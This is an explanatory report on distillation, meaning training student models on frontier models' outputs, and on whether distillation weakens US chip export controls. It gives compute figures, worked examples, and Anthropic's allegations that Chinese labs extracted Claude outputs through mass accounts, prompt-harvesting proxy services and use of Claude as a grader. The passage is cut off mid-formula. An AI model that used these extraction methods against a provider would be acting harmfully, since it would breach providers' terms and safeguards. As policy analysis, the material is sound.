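# Distillation as a route around export controls and compute advantages

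## What is distillation, and why might it undo a compute advantage?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, mostly to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Distillation became a foreign policy issue when American companies accused Chinese competitors of doing it with models they did not own.

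The dispute is about computing power, or compute. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, take enormous amounts of it to build, and since 2022 the US government has tried to keep Chinese developers from getting the chips that supply it. But the companies that build frontier models also sell access to them, typically through an API, a paid interface that lets customers' programs send prompts and receive answers. If a developer without the chips can use a frontier model's answers to reproduce most of its abilities, owning more chips gives a shorter lead than it appears to.

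### How a frontier model is made, and where the compute goes

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters so that the model better predicts each next token in a vast body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to example prompts. Then, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts maths problems or programming tasks, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

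Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, treat this sequence as standard and explain that nobody starts with reinforcement learning because an untrained model almost never produces a right answer to reward. They reproduced the whole pipeline at small scale with chess, where it is practical to test many ways of splitting a training budget. More pretraining made the later reinforcement learning more effective, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one of their small models. Chess models of this size are very different from a frontier system, though a smaller test on mathematical text also found that longer pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective.

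Companies rarely publish how much compute each stage of training uses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually full account for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, by adding up the hours its processors (GPUs) ran. The final training runs took about 1.49 million GPU-hours, of which pretraining the larger of the two base models took about 1.05 million. Reinforcement learning, including all its trial runs, made up 17% of the project's total. Most of that went to generating text, because the reasoning models repeatedly produced attempts averaging over 10,000 tokens each. For the larger reasoning model, this generation used 87% of the energy of its final training phase.

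Those attempts normally have to come from the model in training, and are called on-policy data. Another model's answers are off-policy. The student can imitate them, but they don't show what the student itself does well or badly. So the more a frontier model depends on reinforcement learning, the less of its training a follower (a developer trying to catch up with the frontier) can replace with another model's text. Reinforcement learning has been growing in importance. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on this stage as generally small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' later *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes the leading companies as intent on expanding it. It reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5, and got 18 months of gains from the later stages of training alone. A more extreme case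 is Composer 2.5, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on a Chinese model with downloadable parameters. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own post-training, the stages after pretraining.

The largest item is experimentation, which is easy to miss because it leaves no product behind. Failed runs, trial settings and tests of candidate data made up 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated from financial figures that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. A follower that learns from the leader which ideas work could, in principle, skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's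 is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

The word "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer the abilities of a large model, or a group of models, to one small enough to serve to many users. They proposed training the small model (the student) on all the probabilities the original (the teacher) assigns, including those for wrong answers. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, but this is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. The ratio between those two probabilities contains information about how the teacher generalises, which the plain label "BMW" omits.

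In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s during training came from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

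A language model does the same thing with words. Suppose the text so far is "She spread the toast with", and the teacher assigns the invented probabilities below to four possible continuations and zero to all others. The student starts by giving each of the four words a probability of 0.25. The usual training rule pushes each word's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own.

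| Next word | Teacher's probability | Push if the student sees all four probabilities | Push if the student sees only the word "butter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 0.70 | +0.45 | +0.75 |
| jam | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| honey | 0.08 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| soup | 0.02 | −0.23 | −0.25 |

If the student sees the teacher's probabilities, it learns in one step that jam is nearly as likely as it thought and soup is much less likely. If it sees only the text, it learns that butter is right but lowers the probability of jam as much as that of soup. Many samples of text would supply the missing information: of a hundred answers to the same prompt, about seventy would say butter and twenty jam, and the average update would approach the middle column. But each answer costs money, and in a long piece of text almost no context occurs twice.

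Hinton and colleagues refined this method by raising the temperature, T, in the formula that converts a model's raw score z for each option into a probability: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). T is normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, the four words above have probabilities of about 49, 26, 17 and 8 per cent, so the unlikely options have more influence on the student.

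All this requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which its owner has and customers mostly don't. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that APIs once commonly returned them, at least for the most likely tokens, but many providers have since restricted them for fear of extraction. With language models, distillation now usually means collecting prompts, having the teacher answer them, and fine-tuning the student on the pairs. Unlike a bare label, a text answer can include the teacher's reasoning, from which the student can learn how to break a problem into steps as well as the final answer. Providers have noticed this, and OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original.

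Some writers object to using one word for both methods. In his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert prefers "synthetic data" for training on API text. The broad usage has prevailed, however, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, extends it further to include using a frontier model to grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Here, distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs, and the outputs are text unless the context says otherwise. Companies still use the older method internally. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged them into one student. DeepSeek had the student write its own answers and trained it to bring its probabilities closer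 to the experts', which was possible because DeepSeek owned the experts.

### What the chip controls are for

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the official reasons as weapons development, military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS officials also presented the rules as part of a broader effort to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) traces to a speech Jake Sullivan had given three weeks earlier. In that speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022),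 he put computing, including AI, among the few technologies that would matter most in the coming decade. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) connects the rules to officials' interest in scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as training runs grow. If that tendency held, developers without the best chips would fall behind.

The rules have mostly tightened since. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to develop and deploy frontier models. In January 2026 the government loosened one part. It began to consider licences case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed to refuse. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that it charges a 25% fee in exchange. Morgan Lewis' *BIS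 Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the change covers only chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, which excludes the newest. In November BIS (2026) tightened control again with a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. All of these measures apply to hardware, the means of making it, or time on it, and not to the answers a model sends back to a customer.

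### The argument

That leaves room for a simple argument, which comes in four steps:

1. Frontier capability needs a great deal of compute, and compute is scarce.
2. A model's outputs carry much of its capability.
3. A follower can obtain those outputs without having that compute.
4. A student trained on them gets close enough to the frontier, soon enough, to matter.

Therefore controls on chips, and leads built on compute, protect less than they seem to.

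Much of this reasoning appears in the public case for a crackdown. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a commercial stake, argues in a policy paper that a shortage of compute is what holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close through loopholes in the export rules and large-scale distillation. The "less" in the conclusion is a matter of degree, because a follower still needs chips to train the student. Even if every step holds, the controls may still have some effect. If a step fails, the implications depend on which one. If outputs carry little capability or are hard to get, a lead in compute is safer than the argument suggests. If frontier capability never needed scarce compute, the controls protect little whether or not anyone distils.

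**Compute is necessary and scarce.** Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the output of Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, at under 4% of Nvidia's AI compute for 2026. A developer that reached the frontier with a fraction of the usual compute, and without distilling from another model, would be evidence against this premise. Chinese models can look like that case, and AI Frontiers concluded in mid-2025 that the chip controls had not seriously slowed their improvement. But a developer that builds a strong model with few chips may have found better methods, smuggled hardware, or distilled. Only better methods would show that frontier capability needs less compute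 than people thought, and distillation is what the rest of the argument predicts.

The premise that **outputs carry capability** would be weakened if students matched their teachers on familiar tests but did much worse on new ones. Epoch AI raises this risk and observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall, though this may be because they are smaller. Lambert reports that researchers have often found that training on a teacher's answers makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The premise would also be much weaker if models could learn the most important skills, such as carrying out long tasks with tools, only through their own trial and error.

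**A follower can get the outputs without the compute.** Some can clearly get many of them: Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to three Chinese developers. But Lambert more accurately describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute", because the follower is renting compute on the provider's chips, one answer at a time. The premise would be weaker if providers could reliably identify and cut off such customers, or if they kept their best models to themselves. It would be much weaker if the student's own pretraining and reinforcement learning needed nearly as much compute as the teacher's, since the follower would then still need the scarce chips.

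**The premise that distillation gets followers close enough, soon enough,** is the hardest to test, because "enough" depends on the purpose. A company selling a cheap model can do well some months behind the frontier. A government that fears a rival's cyberweapons may care about when the rival reaches a fixed level of capability, however far ahead its own side is by then. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that AI may soon speed up AI research itself, and that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil lets them lock in gains just before that happens. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new model's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. The premise would look weaker, at least for purposes that need near-parity, if followers kept distilling heavily and the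 gap stayed wide or grew. It would also look weaker if the heaviest distillers came no closer to the frontier than developers that hardly distil. Sokhansanj offers a hint of this, noting that by Anthropic's own count DeepSeek took far less from Claude than MiniMax did, though DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China.

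## What does a rival do with a frontier model's outputs?

The simplest use of a frontier model's outputs is to train a student model to imitate them. Rivals also use frontier models to prepare data, write training problems and grade the student's answers, and each use enters training at a different point.

| Use | What the follower sends | What comes back | Where it enters the student's training |
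|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | Problems or questions | Answers, with some of the reasoning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Agent records | A task and a set of tools | The series of actions the teacher took | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Cleaning and rewriting | Text the follower already has | Corrected, expanded or translated text | Pretraining or supervised fine-tuning |
| Tasks and test environments | A topic, or some existing code | New problems, with tests that check a solution | Reinforcement learning, as exercises |
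| Grading | The student's answers and a list of criteria | Scores | Reinforcement learning, as the reward |

Some of the best evidence about Chinese developers comes from their own publications. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to the review, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies now write software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. The government documents encourage distillation in general but don't instruct anyone to distil American models.

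### From 5,000 answers to a new student

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) traces worked answers from the teacher model to the student model. The researchers, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wanted to reproduce the long, self-correcting reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models, which had come out two months earlier. They collected olympiad-level maths problems and removed any that needed a picture, asked for a proof or lacked a known answer, which left problems with numerical answers that are easy to check. An o1 model then worked through problems of this kind. OpenAI shows only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the texts the researchers gathered were reconstructions of that reasoning.

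The researchers picked about 5,000 of these outputs in which the model reviewed and corrected its own work. They used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to translate them into Chinese, which brought the set to 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in the two languages. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to reproduce the answers.

The training examples were all mathematical, but the student's answers improved on other subjects too. Three experts scored its replies to 100 general questions, most of them about long-term planning. On one half the average rose from about 82 out of 100 to 88, and on the other from 77 to 87. But the student did slightly worse on two sets of factual questions, and its score on a third fell from 69% to 63%. Huang and colleagues attribute this largely to the longer reasoning, in which the student wrote as if it were consulting a search engine it didn't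 have and made up the results. A hundred questions is a small test, but the pattern suggests that a few thousand answers can change how a model approaches a problem without adding much factual knowledge.

The same paper's more famous result came from a different student, built from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-72B. After training on o1 outputs, it solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12, and the researchers put "Surpassing O1-preview" in their subtitle. But *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was o1-mini, not o1-preview, and o1-mini solved 21.

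A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on a frontier model's outputs appeals to developers who are short of compute because an American model answers a difficult question once, at some expense, and the team can then train on the answer as often as it likes. Huang and colleagues were uneasy about how well this worked. They wrote that many groups were probably doing the same without admitting it, and that a field that learned to rely on such shortcuts would stay dependent on whoever made the next advance.

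### Agents at work, and better versions of old data

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps. To repair a program, for example, the teacher might open a file, run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again. The record contains each action and what the computer returned. In fine-tuning, the student learns to predict each of the teacher's actions from everything before it in the record.

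Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists tool use and coding among the Claude capabilities targeted by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It lists data analysis, computer vision and the development of agents that operate a computer as further targets for Moonshot. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert considers the choice natural because no other model quite matched Claude at such work in February 2026. He expected Claude's appeal to fade within months as other models caught up. Reuters' review describes a related case in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on a programming problem. They used the plans to train a smaller model to do the coordinating.

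Useful records also need realistic tasks, and real users are a good source of them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) alleges that MiniMax set up a service offering Anthropic's and OpenAI's models so that it could collect users' prompts and the models' answers. Once a follower has a stock of prompts and the software to process the replies, it can quickly switch to a different model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

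Most distillation, in Lambert's view, is more routine. A developer uses many of a model's tokens to clean up data it already has, and gets a smaller amount of better text. Huang and colleagues also did this. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite existing mathematics solutions in longer, more detailed steps, and trained their student model on those before training it on o1-mini's answers. Alibaba researchers described a larger version in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese training examples, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on them. DeepSeek's alleged use was narrower. Anthropic says the company had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these topics.

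The blog Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects) attributes the demand for frontier models' outputs to a shortage of data. Its author visited most of China's leading AI developers and concluded that the country has no real equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and assess training examples. The author thinks the shortage most affects independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because a developer inside a large technology company can draw on data from the rest of the business. Anthropic has since made its largest allegations against Alibaba, which by this reasoning should have had less need to distil than the independent developers. If the allegations are accurate, a shortage of data is only part of the explanation.

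### Exercises and grades

Reinforcement learning needs many problems and ways of checking the results, and a teacher can write both. For example, the teacher might take a working program, introduce a fault and write tests that fail until the fault is fixed. The follower can then run the tests on its own machines for as many attempts as it likes, without further help from the teacher. Anthropic says that generating tens of thousands of such tasks was one of the main aims of the campaigns it has detected.

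Tests work for code and mathematics, but no program can check whether a legal summary is clear and complete, so developers use a grader, a model that scores the answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) showed that a model's judgements could replace some of the human ones. A model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and a second model, trained to predict those preferences, supplied the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) instead gave the grader a rubric for each question, a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

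Suppose the student has to summarise a lease for a tenant. The rubric gives 3 points for stating the notice period, 2 for explaining the deposit, 4 for inventing nothing and 1 for brevity. The student writes four summaries, and the teacher gives them 10, 7, 6 and 1 points, an average of 6. A common training rule subtracts the average from each score, leaving +4, +1, 0 and −5. Training then makes the first two summaries more likely and the last one less likely, in proportion to these values. This moves the student towards summaries the teacher would score highly, even though the teacher wrote none of them.

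Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way. Lambert thinks Claude is extremely unlikely to have scored answers live during a training run, because the requests came from too many scattered accounts. But a follower can collect scores in advance and train its own grader to predict them, much as Bai and colleagues did with preferences. It can then score any number of answers without the teacher.

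Some of the alleged uses involve no training. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the replies as their own. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to develop its own software, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

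That advisory, from three US security agencies, also covers the distillation of other American companies' models. For example, it says Moonshot distilled data for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics from OpenAI, Google and xAI models as well as from Claude. Its details need careful reading, because it lists GPT-5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. GPT-5 can't have taught the original R1, though it might have taught later versions of V3.

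### How much the companies allegedly took

The most detailed public counts are Anthropic's. The February figures come from its announcement, and the June figure comes from a letter to two US senators, described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). WDEZ reported the September figure for Alibaba, and Constantin reported the September figure for Moonshot. The last column of the table converts each count to tokens using Lambert's rough conversion of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

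| Announced in 2026 | Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| June | Alibaba (22 April to 5 June) | over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |
| September | Alibaba (May to July) | over 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
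| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | 230–575 billion |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, the June campaign targeted agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the 151 million exchanges targeted the step-by-step reasoning of two Claude models. SCSP cautions that the February and June counts are lower bounds and are Anthropic's own allegations, which nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for stricter export controls. It also has traffic records that no outsider can see.

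The companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and Moonshot did not immediately respond in November about its reported switch to Google's and Meta's models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely adopted industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard practice to the US Commerce Department in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

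In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges with Claude came to roughly 150–400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which he worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a dataset ten times as large would be very reasonable. So the two companies could have filled a large fine-tuning dataset from Claude alone. DeepSeek's exchanges would come to less than a fifth of Olmo 3's dataset, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model.

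The result depends heavily on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic hasn't published. Huang and colleagues found that o1-mini averaged 9,903 tokens per answer on the AIME problems, about the bottom of Lambert's range, but only 944 on an easier set of maths problems. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16.4 million exchanges would come to about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's dataset. Agent records can be much longer, but an agent's software usually resends the earlier steps with each new request, so a simple total counts the same text many times.

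A follower also doesn't keep everything it collects. Lambert calls quantity a crude measure and reports that fitting a teacher's outputs into a training process is a research problem. Small amounts can be effective when the aim is narrow. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 10,750 examples from Shanghai Jiao Tong would total about 108 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what Lambert estimates for Moonshot and MiniMax.

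### What the student has to do for itself

None of these uses replaces the student's own attempts. A teacher's off-policy texts show the situations the teacher got into, and a student soon gets into others. If 2% of a student's steps contain a mistake the teacher would never make, the student will finish a 100-step task without one only about 13% of the time. Otherwise it ends up in a situation the teacher's texts don't cover, perhaps with a half-deleted file, and has to learn how to recover. Its own on-policy attempts contain those situations.

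The mathematics of reinforcement learning leads to the same place. Training tries to raise the student's expected reward,

J = E[R(y)], with y drawn from the student,

where R(y) is the reward for an answer y. The average is over answers the student would write itself. To estimate it from the teacher's answers, a developer has to multiply each reward by the ratio p_student(y) / p_teacher(y), which gives less weight to answers the student would rarely produce. A follower usually can't calculate this ratio, because the provider keeps the teacher's probabilities to itself. Knowing them wouldn't help much with long answers anyway. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if the student gives each token just 1% less probability than the teacher does, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The answer then counts for practically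 nothing. The follower can still train the student to imitate it, but that is supervised fine-tuning again.

But imitation can make the later reinforcement learning far more productive. Suppose a student makes eight attempts at each problem and succeeds 1% of the time. On about 92% of problems, all eight attempts fail, and the student learns nothing from them because they all earn the same reward. If the student is first fine-tuned on a teacher's answers and its success rate rises to 30%, all eight attempts fail on only about 6% of problems. The student still has to generate every attempt on chips that the follower owns or rents. Because this takes so much compute, Lambert had expected the dispute over distillation to die down. Instead, the number of exchanges Anthropic alleges rose roughly tenfold between its February and September announcements. Better detection may explain some of the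 increase, but if the counts are even roughly right, followers still find a frontier model's outputs worth collecting.

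## How much computing power does distillation save?

The most thorough public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which guessed in April 2026 that a follower needs several times less compute if it uses distillation. It assumed that the follower starts with about a tenth of the leader's compute, so distillation would narrow the gap but not close it. Epoch AI calls this a weak guess and much of the evidence for it shoddy.

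For some followers, the gap is more than tenfold. Epoch AI's main example compares Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million, each in the latest twelve months for which it had published accounts. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's spending on training at $4.1 billion in 2025. The periods don't quite match, but on these figures Anthropic spent about 19 times as much as Z.ai and about 29 times as much as MiniMax. Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, is presumably closer to Anthropic.

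### Three ways to narrow the gap

A follower short of compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or use the leader's models. Epoch AI judges each option by whether it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new training method halves the compute everyone needs, a leader with ten times the follower's compute still has a tenfold advantage.

Inventing better methods fails this test. Finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some of the best ideas save more in larger training runs, so they help the leader most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment with the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. At 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design to reach the same quality, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needed 26 times less. Scarcity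 does push developers towards efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced well-known examples, including GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning in the lease example. A leader may also hesitate to risk an enormous training run on an unproven idea.

Copying methods works better, and it sometimes works quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, from a rough public description within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But leaders also copy followers, which is easy when followers publish their methods, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that copying gives followers enough of an advantage to offset a tenfold gap in computing power.

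The benefit of using the leader's models is more one-sided. A follower gets a better teacher than it could build itself, while the leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI therefore considers distillation the most promising of the three.

### What DeepSeek's students learned

Much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using the company's reasoning model, R1, to generate about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them. Epoch AI's notes say these models learned from R1's full output probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. That makes the results more relevant to a rival that can see only a model's text, although the examples included R1's full reasoning, which OpenAI or Anthropic would hide.

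The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. MATH tests competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
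| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

In the last row, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of showing it R1's answers. At 512 attempts per step, that is over five million attempts, yet the model did worse on every test than the student that had imitated R1. Imitation also took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the examples total about 4 billion tokens, which DeepSeek went through two or three times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining a model of the same size on 5.5 trillion tokens, over 450 times as many as the student saw in fine-tuning.

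But running the best student doesn't take much less computing power than running R1, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The smaller students take much less, but they lose ability unevenly. The smallest keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

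The 32-billion-parameter student scored 70.3% on AIME 2024 but 56.3% on the newer AIME 2025 when Ettinger and colleagues tested it. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1's score fell less, from 79.8% to about 75%. Different teams ran these tests, so the comparison is rough, but the student appears to be further behind its teacher than the first table suggests.

### Why the saving has no single value

Scores like these can be converted into compute by estimating how much pretraining a model would need to match them without distillation. For the R1 students, Epoch AI found that distillation was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute several-fold on GPQA, but by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A likely reason, suggested by the Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment, is that worked answers improve a student's approach to problems more than its factual knowledge, and GPQA requires both. If so, the MATH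 result is a poor guide to how much compute a follower saves in general.

How much distillation helps depends on the student model as well as the subject. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports fine-tuning a small Llama model on answers, with reasoning, from recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.4% when it was trained on final answers alone. On MATH, training with the reasoning raised its score to only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for final answers alone. DeepSeek's smallest student had half as many parameters but scored 83.9% on its set of MATH problems. It started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, so it may already have had much of the ability it needed.

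Epoch AI therefore looked for cases where a student kept most of its ability across many tests. One was Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation and trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3. Since the two models are the same size, that is roughly a sixfold saving in pretraining compute. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Olmo 3 had other improvements. It also describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, which is too strong, since Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, claim only to have narrowed the gap. The later Olmo 3.1 beats Qwen 3 on AIME 2025, by 78.1% to 70.9%, but loses on GPQA, by 57.5% to 67.3%.

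The sixfold figure also leaves out the computing power used to make the data. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the project generated synthetic data using millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer and on donated cloud services. The final training runs took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. Hours on different chips aren't equivalent, but running the teacher models clearly took a large part of the total computing power.

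Epoch AI's other case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging from their speed, Epoch guesses that they have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but preference votes can understate differences in ability, and a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. "Several times" is a fair reading of this mixed evidence, but a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

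### A formula for the student

Controlled experiments give cleaner answers, though in conditions further from a rival's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They measured quality by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token in real text:

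L_S = L_T + M × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N_S the student's number of parameters and D_S the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. As the student grows or sees more text, the part in brackets shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. M reflects how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate:

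M = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁)

L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached on the same amount of text without a teacher, and the other symbols are fitted constants. When the teacher gets better, L_T falls but M rises. For a small student, the rise in M can eventually outweigh the fall in L_T, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A follower training a small model may therefore do better with a mid-range teacher than with the strongest one available.

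The accompanying cost formula shows where the saving comes from. If F(N) is the compute a model with N parameters needs to process one token, and the teacher has N_T parameters and trained on D_T tokens, then

total compute ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T.

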